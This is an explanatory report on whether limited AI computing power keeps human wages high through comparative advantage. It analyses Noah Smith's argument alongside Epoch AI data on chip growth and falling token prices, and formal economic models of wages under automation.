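# Does AI computing power stay scarce enough to protect human jobs?

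## Why does the argument that people keep their jobs depend on scarce compute?

Compute is the computing power that artificial intelligence (AI) needs, supplied by specialized chips in data centers. Even if AI one day does every job better than people can, some economists think employers might still pay people to work, because there may never be enough compute for AI to do everything. Many AI engineers and investors expect employers to stop paying people in that case.

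Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, published a widely discussed version of that reply in March 2024, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, and reposted it in 2026 with a new preface. He was answering technologists who picture automation leaving people with fewer and fewer tasks. That picture doesn't fit the historical record well, since the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation. Smith suggests that new kinds of work appeared faster than machines took over old ones. But this pattern may not continue if machines can do the new work too, so Smith doesn't rely on it. He grants that AI may someday beat people at every conceivable task.

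Even then, Smith argues, it is possible, "perhaps even likely", that most people will have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. The original essay has a section explaining why this outcome is possible but not guaranteed. Smith's argument is that people can keep good jobs however capable AI becomes, if some limit holds down the total amount of work AI can do and the same limit does not hold down human work. For Smith, that limit is compute. The scarcity premise is the assumption that compute stays limited enough for its owners to reserve AI for high-value tasks and leave other tasks to people.

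### The investor and the secretary

The argument rests on comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo formalized in 1817, according to Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*. A producer has an absolute advantage in a task when it does the task better than others. It has a comparative advantage when it gives up less than others do by spending its time on that task. This opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same resource. Someone can be worse than everyone else at every task and still have a comparative advantage in one of them.

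Smith illustrates this with an example from a textbook by Greg Mankiw, who took it from Paul Samuelson. A venture capitalist called Marc types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent making deals. Smith gives no figures, but suppose Marc makes $1,000 an hour from deals and can type a letter in half an hour, while the secretary needs a full hour. Typing it himself would cost him $500 in lost deals, so he gains by hiring the secretary at any wage below $500 an hour. If Marc gets better at deals and makes $4,000 an hour, he gains at any wage below $2,000 an hour, even though the secretary types no faster than before.

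This is why Smith thinks AI could raise human pay as well as preserve it. He suggests that in a society with an income of $10 million per person, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But workers may earn less than the most an employer would pay, because other secretaries may offer to type for $20. Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from the trade but, as Econlib points out, not how they divide the gain.

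The example also works only because there is one Marc. If he could rent an exact copy of himself for $5 an hour, the letter would cost him $2.50, and no secretary could charge more than that. Smith calls the limit on Marc's hours a producer-specific constraint, meaning it limits one kind of producer and not another. Software itself has no such limit, because anyone who has the files can copy them. But running each copy takes chips, and people don't need chips to think. *Generative AI*, an earlier post by Smith and the pseudonymous AI researcher roon, had already compared AI's limited resources to Marc's limited day. The 2024 essay explicitly treats compute as the counterpart of his hours.

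### The doctor and the gigaflop

Smith then gives an example in which an AI uses a gigaflop of compute to see a patient for an hour. A gigaflop is a billion arithmetic operations, a trivial amount for a modern chip, but here it stands for some block of compute. The hour with the AI is worth $1,000, while an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. Based on those two figures alone, the patient should see the AI.

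But the same gigaflop would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer, so the $1,000 appointment has an opportunity cost of $2,000, a net loss of $1,000. Smith assumes that anything else the human doctor could do with the hour is worth much less than the $200 she produces by seeing the patient. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total. If the AI sees the patient instead, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor produces elsewhere, which comes to less than $1,200. So the human sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it.

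The argument assumes that using compute to treat the patient means giving up the engineering. That is true with a single gigaflop. But suppose there is a second gigaflop, and the first has already done all the engineering worth doing. The second then has no $2,000 job to do. If its next-best use is worth $100, using it on the patient costs $100 and yields $1,000, so the AI replaces the doctor even though neither's medical skill has changed.

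She could try to keep the patient by charging less, but how much less depends on the cost of replacing her. If the work divides evenly, a fifth of a gigaflop does what she does in an hour. When a gigaflop is worth $2,000 elsewhere, replacing her for an hour costs $400. That is more than the $200 the hour is worth to the patient, so she can charge up to $200. If a gigaflop is worth only $100 elsewhere, she can charge at most $20, because that is what replacing her would cost. She still has a comparative advantage in something, as everyone always does, but she no longer has the high-paying job in Smith's title.

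So the argument depends on the value of the last use of compute, once the more valuable uses are met. The first engineering project may be worth $2,000 and the ten-millionth only $50. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that compute limits the replacement of workers only to the extent that many extremely valuable tasks each take an enormous amount of it. According to the post, most valuable work probably doesn't need that much compute, because the cost of having AI do any given task has fallen fast. Smith answers that a richer society keeps finding more valuable things for AI to do, so no amount of abundance brings the opportunity cost to zero. The arithmetic in the example can't settle this claim about demand.

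### Three meanings of "scarce"

Some of the disagreement over the essay arises because "scarce" can mean that compute is finite, that it is costly to produce, or that it is valuable in another use. Smith's argument depends only on the third meaning, but critics often argue against the other two.

Smith's essay invites this confusion by relying on the fact that the world will always have a limited amount of compute, however fast companies build more. This is true but gives the argument little support. The air in the atmosphere is also finite, yet nobody gives anything up by breathing. A finite stock of compute protects a doctor's job only if even the last gigaflop is more valuable in some other use than in seeing her patient. For the same reason, critics can't refute the argument just by pointing to a large increase in compute. A thousandfold increase leaves the doctor's position unchanged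 if the uses that compete for it have grown just as much.

Johannes Hoefler, a reader whose comment Smith quotes in an update to the essay, asked whether AI would become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels did, and what would then remain of the argument. Smith correctly replies that what a thing costs to make is different from what it could earn elsewhere. A parking space in the middle of a city, for example, is expensive to rent even though it costs little to pave. Chips that are cheap to make could likewise command a high price if every one of them had a lucrative use.

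Still, the cost of production can affect prices if supply can grow. If anyone could add parking spaces whenever the rent rose above the cost of paving, rents would drop toward that cost. They don't, because there is no more land in the city center. Smith's argument depends on a similar limit on the supply of compute, and pointing out that opportunity cost differs from production cost does not show that such a limit exists.

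Compute can be worth a little or a lot in another use. At $100 a gigaflop, it is still scarce in this sense, because using a gigaflop for one thing means giving up $100 of something else. Comparative advantage holds at any price above zero, but good pay requires a much higher price. The essay moves rather quickly from compute having some value in another use to its having enough value to keep pay good.

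### Limits that people share with AI

Energy also limits AI, but Smith does not count it as a producer-specific constraint, because people need energy too. If chips are the bottleneck and every chip is already running, a data center owner has no use for more electricity, and a doctor can heat her house at an ordinary price. But if chips are plentiful, anyone with electricity can turn it into more AI work. The power that heats the doctor's house could then run an AI that produces several times what she does, and the AI's owner can afford to outbid her for it. She may keep her comparative advantage in medicine and still not earn enough from it to live on.

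Smith's own example of this is the horse. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them. The main problem was that horses took up urban land for stables and human time for their care, and both had become more valuable in other uses. Food mattered less because calories were getting cheaper. A reader replying to Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless*, another defense of human work, raised the same worry about people. The reader argued that if AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and takes fewer physical resources to run, people have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because the resources that sustain them would produce more if they were used to run AI.

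Smith had conceded much of this within days of publishing, in emails that the blogger Steve Newman posted as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024). Newman asked him to imagine a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth, and asked why such a ruler would feed and house inefficient human workers when the same resources could go into chip factories that soon pay for themselves. Newman granted that compute is always limited in the short term, but asked whether investment would go into raising that limit over the long run. Smith replied that comparative advantage needs a producer-specific constraint, which here means a limit on how much compute anyone can build. He wrote about the long run, "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations."

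Smith and Newman then agreed on a summary of the possible outcomes. If a natural constraint stops people from efficiently turning resources into ever more AI, there should be plenty of human work. A government could get the same result by imposing a limit, such as a cap on data centers' energy use. Or it could share out the wealth, perhaps by nationalizing natural resources, so that people might lack conventional jobs but would not need them. If none of these happens, a potentially large part of the population faces poverty. Smith added that this last outcome also requires AI to replace human skills across the board. Newman did not expect a serious natural constraint to arise, and Smith did not argue that one would.

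### The 2026 preface

In the preface to his reposted essay, Smith says there might be constraints on the total amount of AI that don't apply to people, and that if there are, comparative advantage will ensure that people still have good jobs. He complains that most people had read the essay as a promise that jobs would survive no matter how good AI gets. He suggests two possible constraints, compute itself and restrictions on the energy, land and other resources that data centers may use, and says that both amount to some sort of restriction on data centers.

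Smith is right that his 2024 essay was more careful than its reputation. He wrote "possible" throughout and discussed the horses. But he also treated the limit on compute as a permanent fact, whereas in the preface he treats it as a condition that legislators may have to create. He now says that readers can take the essay as advocating laws to keep AI from consuming too much of the energy and land that people need, though perhaps not the hard cap on data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. A legal limit would protect workers by the same mechanism as a shortage of chips, but it would depend on politics, while the protection described in the 2024 essay depended mostly on economics.

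Smith went further a few weeks later in *AI's big messaging pivot* (2026), where he explained why many people doubt that new tasks will always turn up for human workers. If AI becomes better at everything, he wrote, comparative advantage is the only economic value people have left, and that value keeps falling as more data centers compete with them for land, food and energy.

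## How fast is compute growing, and how fast is the price of using AI falling?

Chip makers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so every count of the world's compute is an estimate. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had together sold chips with the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Running them all would take over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice the average consumption of New York City.

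The unit here is the H100-equivalent, which counts each chip by its performance relative to one H100. Epoch AI compares the chips' peak speeds at arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is good enough for much AI work. By this measure, an A100, the previous model, counts as about a third of an H100.

In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman (2025) use different methods to estimate different companies' chip sales. For Nvidia and AMD, they divide reported revenue by an estimated average price per chip. For Google, they estimate what the company spends on chips, what each chip costs to make, and the profit margin of Broadcom, which supplies them. They base Amazon's total largely on the size of two known data centers, and Huawei's on other analysts' figures. The margins of error are wide. Amazon, for example, may have deployed anywhere from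 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. The estimates also count chips when they are sold, and a chip can sit unused for some time until a data center is ready for it.

### Additions and the total stock

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October it published a lower figure for new capacity, which had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. The earlier average included 2023, when excitement over ChatGPT drove sales up about sixfold. The Nvidia and Google chips in Epoch AI's table total about 117,000 H100-equivalents for the first quarter of 2023 and 534,000 for the last.

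Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recently started shipping its new Rubin chips but recorded no revenue from them in its quarter ending in July.

Both rates describe the compute sold each quarter. The January announcement referred to total capacity, but Emberson fitted the trend to quarterly sales in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Smith's argument depends on the total stock, since old chips supply compute along with new ones. Suppose companies sell 1 million H100-equivalents in one year, 2.5 million in the next and 6.25 million in the third. Sales grow 2.5 times a year, but the stock goes from 1 million to 3.5 million to 9.75 million. That is growth of 3.5 times and then 2.8 times, and the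 multiple gets closer to 2.5 each year. If sales level off, the stock still grows until companies retire chips as fast as they buy them.

Better chips account for only part of this growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, buyers have to spend about 1.7 times as much each year as the year before to get 2.5 times as much new compute. The purchase price of raw computing power therefore falls by about a third a year, which is slow compared with the price falls described below.

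### Why capacity for AI work can outgrow the chips

H100-equivalents are a poor guide to how much work AI agents can do. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw 8-bit compute, which H100-equivalents measure, had grown only 2.6 times.

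The gap comes from how chips perform inference, which means running a trained model. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time. Tokens are the small units of text in which companies measure and price model use. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with stored results from the conversation so far. A faster processor helps little if it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

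Agents make this worse because their conversations are long. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* tests hardware by replaying coding sessions in which the text grows with each step and passes 100,000 tokens. The stored results take up memory until the agent finishes, so a chip with more memory can serve more agents at once.

H100-equivalents, the usual unit of computing power, can understate how much work a chip does in practice. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Epoch AI's sales data count it as one H100-equivalent, but it produces up to 1.9 times as much text with one common model, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found a similar gap between two newer Nvidia systems in *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. On paper, the newer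 system should do 1.25 times as much work per dollar as the older one. In tests it did up to 2.31 times as much, partly because its larger memory allowed a more efficient way of spreading the model across the chips.

These are best cases, and Li's 4.6 is a single year's figure that may partly reflect buyers' one-time switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Li's new index, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), is probably closer to what matters for jobs than a count of H100s, because it includes memory and communication between chips. Even this growth may not be enough, since token demand appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

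### The price of matching an old model

An employer deciding between a person and an AI usually pays for the AI by the token rather than buying chips. Token prices alone are not very informative, because a token from a weak model is worth less than one from a strong model. Economists and AI researchers therefore look at the price at fixed capability, which is the lowest price of running any model that reaches a given score on a test.

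Epoch AI did this in early 2025 for six tests. It took the score of a well-known model, such as GPT-4, as the bar. It then listed the cheapest models that had cleared the bar at each later date, and fitted a trend line to their prices. One of the tests consists of PhD-level science questions, on which GPT-4 scored 33%. The price of matching that score fell like this:

| Date | Cheapest model so far | Score | Price per million tokens |
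|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months. That is a factor of 27 a year comparing only the first and last prices, and 40 a year on Epoch AI's trend line, which starts above the first price and ends below the last. Most of the fall came in the six months to May 2024. The required score was also low, given that the questions have four possible answers and guessing gets 25%.

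Across all the tests and performance levels, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. The top figure is an extrapolation from seven months of data. The price of matching a later model, GPT-4o, on the same science questions fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in that time, a factor of about 60. The trend line through those few prices gives roughly 900 only if the same pace continues for a full year. Epoch AI noted that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

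Those data stop in early 2025, and all the models in the table are now far behind the best available. Prices have kept falling since then. A newer Epoch AI report, which Stewart (2026) summarized in *The Epoch Brief* in October, found that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. One reason is that open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and run on suitable hardware, quickly catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

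### Why other studies find slower falls

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given test score fell by 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and late 2025. The study calculated the price of running the whole test by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. The number of tokens matters because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model's tokens cost half as much but it uses ten times as many, each answer costs five times as much. The study also used far more models than Epoch AI and left out the first years of the market, when prices may have been unusually high.

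Their average also covers a wide range. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. For real software tasks, they had 21 prices, too few to rule out that prices didn't fall.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds much slower price declines, using list prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for models that cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, falling by a factor of about 1.9 a year, and every 1.55 years for models between $0.50 and $5. Above $5, the fitted trend has prices halving every 3.59 years, but it explains only 3% of the variation in prices.

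Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Du groups models by price without holding their ability fixed, so his cheap group contains whatever was cheap at the time. A cheap model in 2026 can do far more than one in 2023, but his rate of price decline doesn't include that improvement. A model that becomes ten times cheaper may also move to a lower price group instead of speeding up the decline in its original one. Gundlach and colleagues' method is therefore the better guide for an employer who wants a fixed job done. Du's flagship prices are more useful to a buyer who always wants the best model, and those prices have not clearly fallen.

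### How much of the fall is compute?

The price of using AI can fall because the work takes less compute, the compute gets cheaper, or the seller takes less profit. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking only at open-weight models. Many companies compete to run the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. After the researchers also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining decline was a factor of about 3 per year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

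Algorithmic progress bears most directly on Smith's argument because it lowers the compute needed for a task, whatever happens to compute rent, the market price of using a unit of compute for an hour. In the earlier example, an AI needed a fifth of a gigaflop to do a doctor's hour of work, which cost $400 at $2,000 a gigaflop. If better algorithms cut that to a fifteenth, the cost drops to $133 without any new chips, which is less than the $200 that her hour is worth to the patient. But the same algorithms would presumably help the AI engineer too. If a gigaflop of engineering became worth $6,000, replacing the doctor would cost $400 again.

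Falling profit margins explain some of the rest. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. Du takes this as evidence that the high price reflected market power, though R1 may also have been cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices dropped suddenly for mid-scoring closed models but not for open ones, which also suggests competition. Employers benefit from a price cut whatever its cause, but cuts that come from shrinking margins can't continue once the margins are gone.

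### From a test score to an hour of work

The price of reaching a given score fell, but the total cost of running these tests stayed level or rose. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the software test on some models cost thousands of dollars, because people wanted better results and got them from larger models that reasoned for longer. Agents add to the cost because they work over many turns. A talk summarized in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* put a typical agent task at 20 to 100 turns, with the model reading the conversation and responding in each one. A model that reads an average of 50,000 tokens per turn would read 2.5 million over 50 turns. That would cost 30 cents at $0.12 per million tokens and $12.50 at $5 per million, before any discount for text already processed.

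A test score is also a weak stand-in for a job. A science question has a correct answer and takes one attempt, while a doctor or an accountant has to work out what the problem is and notice when something has gone wrong. To compare an AI with a worker, an employer needs to know the replication cost, which is the compute rent times the compute needed to do what the person does in an hour. None of these three studies measures it. The comparison also depends on how often the AI fails. If an attempt costs $5 and half the attempts succeed, each success costs $10 on average, plus the pay of whoever checks which attempts succeeded.

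## What happens to wages if AI labor can be produced on demand?

Economists have one rule for the long-run price of labor and another for the long-run price of manufactured goods. AI labor is both labor and a manufactured good, and *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Byrnes, 2025) shows that the two rules contradict each other when applied to it.

An economy has no fixed amount of work to share out, so labor generally keeps its value when a country's population grows. Wages may dip for a while, but people find new productive things to do. Manufactured goods, by contrast, generally get cheaper in the long run when demand for them grows. If demand for socks quadruples overnight, socks cost more until manufacturers build new factories. Then the price comes back down, and it may fall further as manufacturers gain experience.

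Byrnes applies both rules to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means chips, software, electricity and robots that together can do whatever ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new skills. The rule for labor implies that AGI stays expensive because it keeps finding valuable things to do, and that people keep a well-paid niche. The rule for goods implies that factories keep making more AGI until it is cheap, and that people who compete with it can't earn enough to eat.

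Supply and demand for AI both grow quickly. Companies can make large profits by producing more AI when the price is high, and by putting it to new uses when the price is low. With socks, this growth ends when the factories catch up with demand. Byrnes thinks that with AI it continues until solar cells and factories cover the Earth, because AI workers keep inventing new work for AI. The price at any moment depends on whether supply or demand is growing faster.

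If both curves keep moving, the world economy grows by far more than 100% a year, and economic history suggests that this is impossible. Byrnes calls this a trilemma because nobody can consistently believe the rule for labor, the rule for goods and the lesson about growth all at once. He would give up the lesson about growth. (He also assumes that markets and laws keep working and that AI doesn't take over, which he doubts.)

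The trilemma doesn't show which curve moves faster, but in a footnote Byrnes guesses that running AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour at early 2025 prices. If so, compute rent would have to rise more than 200-fold before replacing a worker with AGI cost $20 an hour. He based this guess on estimates of how much computation a human brain does, but the first AI systems to match people may be much less efficient.

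### The most an employer would pay

An employer has no reason to pay a person more than it costs to have AI do the same work. Let *r* be the compute rent, *h* what a person produces in an hour, and *a* what AI produces with one unit of compute. Replacing an hour of the person's work takes *h/a* units of compute, so the highest possible wage is

*w* = *r* × (*h/a*)

In Smith's example, a doctor's appointment is worth $200 and an AI's, which takes one gigaflop, is worth $1,000, so *h/a* is 0.2. If five human appointments are as good as one AI appointment, then when a gigaflop rents for $800, the doctor can charge at most a fifth of that, or $160.

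But five ordinary appointments may not add up to one excellent one. Suppose the patient wants only one appointment. Seeing the AI leaves the patient better off by $1,000 minus the rent. Seeing the doctor leaves the patient better off by $200 minus her fee. She therefore has to charge no more than the rent minus $800. (This applies when the rent is below $1,000. Above that, the AI costs more than the appointment is worth, and she can charge up to $200.)

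| Rent of a gigaflop | Highest fee if five human appointments replace one AI appointment | Highest fee if the patient wants only one |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $900 | $180 | $100 |
| $800 | $160 | $0 |
| $100 | $20 | $0 |

Typing is closer to the middle column, since two slow typists can do the work of a fast one, while surgery is closer to the last column. In the last column, a worker's pay can reach zero while compute is still expensive, and she then has to look for another job where she has a comparative advantage.

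Newman raised objections of this kind with Smith in 2024, arguing that people would do lower-quality work than AI and that employing them would involve more overhead. Smith's essay addresses quality with an example in which a doctor gets the job even though the AI is five times better. The example works when a gigaflop is worth $2,000 in other uses. If it is worth less than $800, a patient who wants one appointment will choose the AI even if the doctor charges nothing.

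Any extra overhead from employing the doctor lowers the most she can charge by the same amount. If scheduling and supervising her costs $30 an hour more than using the AI, her highest fee in the middle column drops from $160 to $130 when compute rents for $800. When compute rents for $100, the overhead exceeds the $20 she could have charged, so she loses the work. Smith's answer, that compute has more valuable uses, therefore outweighs the overhead only while compute is expensive.

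### Does a richer society keep the ceiling up?

Smith expects a richer society's growing demands to raise the opportunity cost of compute "without limit", but the wage ceiling can fall even while the rent on compute rises a great deal.

Suppose better algorithms let a gigaflop do ten times as much work of every kind, so that replacing an hour of the doctor's work takes 0.02 gigaflops instead of 0.2. If a gigaflop rented for $800 before, its rent has to reach $8,000 to keep her wage ceiling at $160 an hour. If the rent rises only to $4,000, compute is five times as valuable, much as Smith predicts, but her ceiling still falls by half, to $80.

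Adding chips has the same effect. Suppose users rent 1,000 gigaflops at $800 each, for a total of $800,000. If the number of gigaflops then grows tenfold but spending grows only fivefold, each gigaflop rents for $400, and the doctor's ceiling is again $80. Whether AI output grows through better algorithms or more chips, the ceiling falls unless spending on compute grows as fast as the total work AI does.

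Smith gives a good reason to expect spending to grow, but not to expect it to grow that fast. Capacity for agent work recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given test score to about a third each year. If both rates applied to ordinary work, AI output would grow about 14-fold a year, and spending would have to grow as fast. These figures come from different periods and may not carry over from tests to jobs, but even half that pace would be hard for spending to match for long.

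### How much compute does an hour of work take?

The ratio *h/a* differs enormously between jobs. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* uses an interactive model that divides the market for cognitive work into five tiers. In the model's default settings, AI needs 100,000 tokens to do an hour of routine human work, 100 million for an hour of expert work and 10 billion for an hour of frontier work. At a flat price of $1 per million tokens, the wage ceiling would be 10 cents an hour for routine work, $100 for expert work and $10,000 for frontier work.

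The author says that most of these defaults came "out of thin air and intuition", and users can change them. In the three scenarios that the post describes, compute is never what saves people's jobs:

- In the first, employment in cognitive work is 28% below the baseline by 2030, while pay for the more difficult work has risen.
- In the mildest, AI does most of the work by 2040, but everyone who wants a job has one and wages are still rising. What protects people is that AI remains unable to do some tasks.
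- In the most extreme, almost nobody does cognitive work by 2034, and AI still uses much less compute than is available.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that most human work takes little compute. They also leave out physical work and jobs that customers want a person to do. Krier objected that the tasks in a job may not be separable. If a job fails whenever one part of it fails, the part that AI can't do becomes more valuable as AI improves the rest, and the worker's pay rises. The author accepts this but replies that the effect stops helping workers once AI can do every part of the job for less than they can.

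### What happens in formal models

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the wage ceiling in a whole economy. In the model, AI can do every task given enough compute, the stock of compute grows without bound, and doubling every kind of work doubles output. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for growth to continue, from supplementary work, such as the arts or hospitality, which can stay the same while the economy grows.

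AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing economy. People may still work alongside it, and they earn exactly the ceiling, which is the value of the compute their work saves. AI may never do some of the supplementary work, but people in those jobs earn less than the ceiling, because employers would automate the work if they earned more.

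In this model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant above zero. So Smith is right that abundance doesn't make compute worthless, but abundance alone doesn't raise its value without limit either. The value stays above zero because the economy expands every kind of bottleneck work together and never runs out of good uses for compute. The model also implies that if algorithms improved equally at every task, the value of compute would rise in the same proportion and wages wouldn't change. If algorithms improved only at medicine, doctors' pay would fall.

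Smith's reply is stronger when AI also does scientific research. Restrepo's equations then imply that wages keep rising, because new technology makes each unit of compute more productive, so the compute saved by an hour of human work is worth more. Labor's share of total income still goes to zero, because compute keeps growing while the human workforce stays fixed.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model AI as a kind of capital, like factories and other machines. Tasks differ in how much compute they need, and machines can do all those below a steadily rising threshold. The tasks complement each other, so people who do the remaining ones earn more as machines multiply. Wages depend on whether automation, which leaves fewer tasks that only people can do, outpaces investment, which makes those tasks more valuable.

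Automation can outpace investment well before machines can do everything. In one example with ten units of capital for every unit of labor, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Wages then plunge by about 85%, and by the time machines can do 91% of tasks, a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of capital.

Korinek and Suh also simulate four paths over time:

| Path of automation | What happens to wages |
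|---|---|
| Gradual, with some tasks always left to people | Rise indefinitely |
| Complete in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A sudden burst, then gradual | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

On the two paths with complete automation, labor's share of income shrinks toward zero as capital accumulates. On the gradual path, it falls only a little.

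Smith cites this model in an update to his essay and accepts that it predicts a sudden, large fall in wages, though not to zero. He thinks the fall comes when machines take over the last task, but it comes earlier in both simulations that reach full automation. Such a large fall is also hard to reconcile with the high-paying jobs he promises in his title.

Restrepo sounds more hopeful because he proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they would produce more there than they add to the AI economy, the economy isn't using them efficiently, and competition should fix that. But his "before" is an economy with no compute at all. Wages after the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model also equal what people would earn with no automation. Workers today earn more than that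 because of the machines they work with, and they could lose that extra pay without contradicting either model.

### Can investors compete the rent away?

An extension of Korinek and Suh's model separates compute from other capital. Suppose AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, but companies haven't yet built the chips to run it. Compute earns very high returns, and all new investment goes into it. Wages fall as AI replaces people in those tasks, then rise again once everyone has moved to work that AI still can't do. The return on compute keeps falling until it matches the return on other capital.

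The argument for elastic supply, meaning supply that expands a lot when the price rises a little, is that high rents on chips attract the investment that brings them down. Korinek and Suh warn that this adjustment may take a long time, and until it ends, scarce compute can protect some workers much as Smith describes.

Smith doubts that supply can expand this way mainly because of Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so he concludes that something other than energy must be making chips difficult to produce. Smith answered only "Yep" when Newman argued by email that costlier factories don't stop the world from building more of them, and that companies could keep building the current generation even if the next became too expensive for anyone to build.

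Rock's Law is therefore weak evidence for a permanent limit on compute. A newer factory can also produce far more computing power than an older one, so its higher price doesn't necessarily make each computation more expensive.

### What a low wage can buy

A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that a "high" or "low" wage means little without the price of other goods. A wage of 10 cents an hour would be a disaster at today's prices, but many goods would be very cheap if AI did all the work of growing, making and delivering them. Dollar wages could plummet while the price of manufactured goods fell even faster.

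Land doesn't get cheaper just because labor does. Suppose the doctor earns $200 an hour and spends half of it on rent and half on everything else. Her hourly pay then falls to $20 and the price of everything else falls by 99%, but her rent stays the same. What she used to buy with an hour's pay now costs $101, so she can afford about a fifth of it. If her rent had also fallen by 99%, the same things would cost $2, and she could buy ten times as much as before.

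When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to their model, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if some tasks always require people. In their simulation, the owners of that resource receive 10% of all income, and wages peak after about 10 years. Restrepo points out that total income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labor. Land income helps a doctor who owns her home more than one who rents.

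Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that she earns enough. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an earlier post by the interactive model's author, notes that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today, even though they all have a comparative advantage in something. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that people in richer countries could stay employed while the labor market got steadily worse for them.

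## Do shortages of chips, memory and power keep compute scarce?

The companies that sell AI ran short of compute during 2026, which makes the year a partial test of Smith's argument. AI was not yet better than people at everything, so we can't tell from it what happens once AI is. But if scarcity protects workers, the shortage should already have raised compute rents and pushed AI out of its least valuable uses, and some of that work should have gone back to people.

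### How many tokens can the world's chips produce?

Emberson and Sevilla compared supply with demand in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). They imagined a single open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, running on all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

They then estimated how long a 72-chip system takes to serve a group of users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. Fetching data from memory takes 0.5 milliseconds per user, plus about 869 milliseconds for the model itself, which all the users share. The system can do both jobs at once, so the time for *B* users is whichever is longer:

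*t* = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

With 100 users, the system takes 919 milliseconds and spends nearly all of that time fetching the model. With 800 users it takes 1,269 milliseconds, so it produces eight times as much text in 38% more time. Past about 870 users, the speed of arithmetic becomes the limit, and serving more people at once brings no further saving.

Chips run slower in practice than their rated speeds, so Emberson and Sevilla adjusted the model to match 111 test runs. They concluded that the chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second with these short prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Coding agents often use long prompts, so a shortage affects them first.

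Emberson and Sevilla expect this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. As evidence of demand, they cite the tokens Google processes, which grew about tenfold in a year, as did an outside estimate for all providers. They warn that nobody knows which models produced those tokens, and that price cuts encouraged people to use more.

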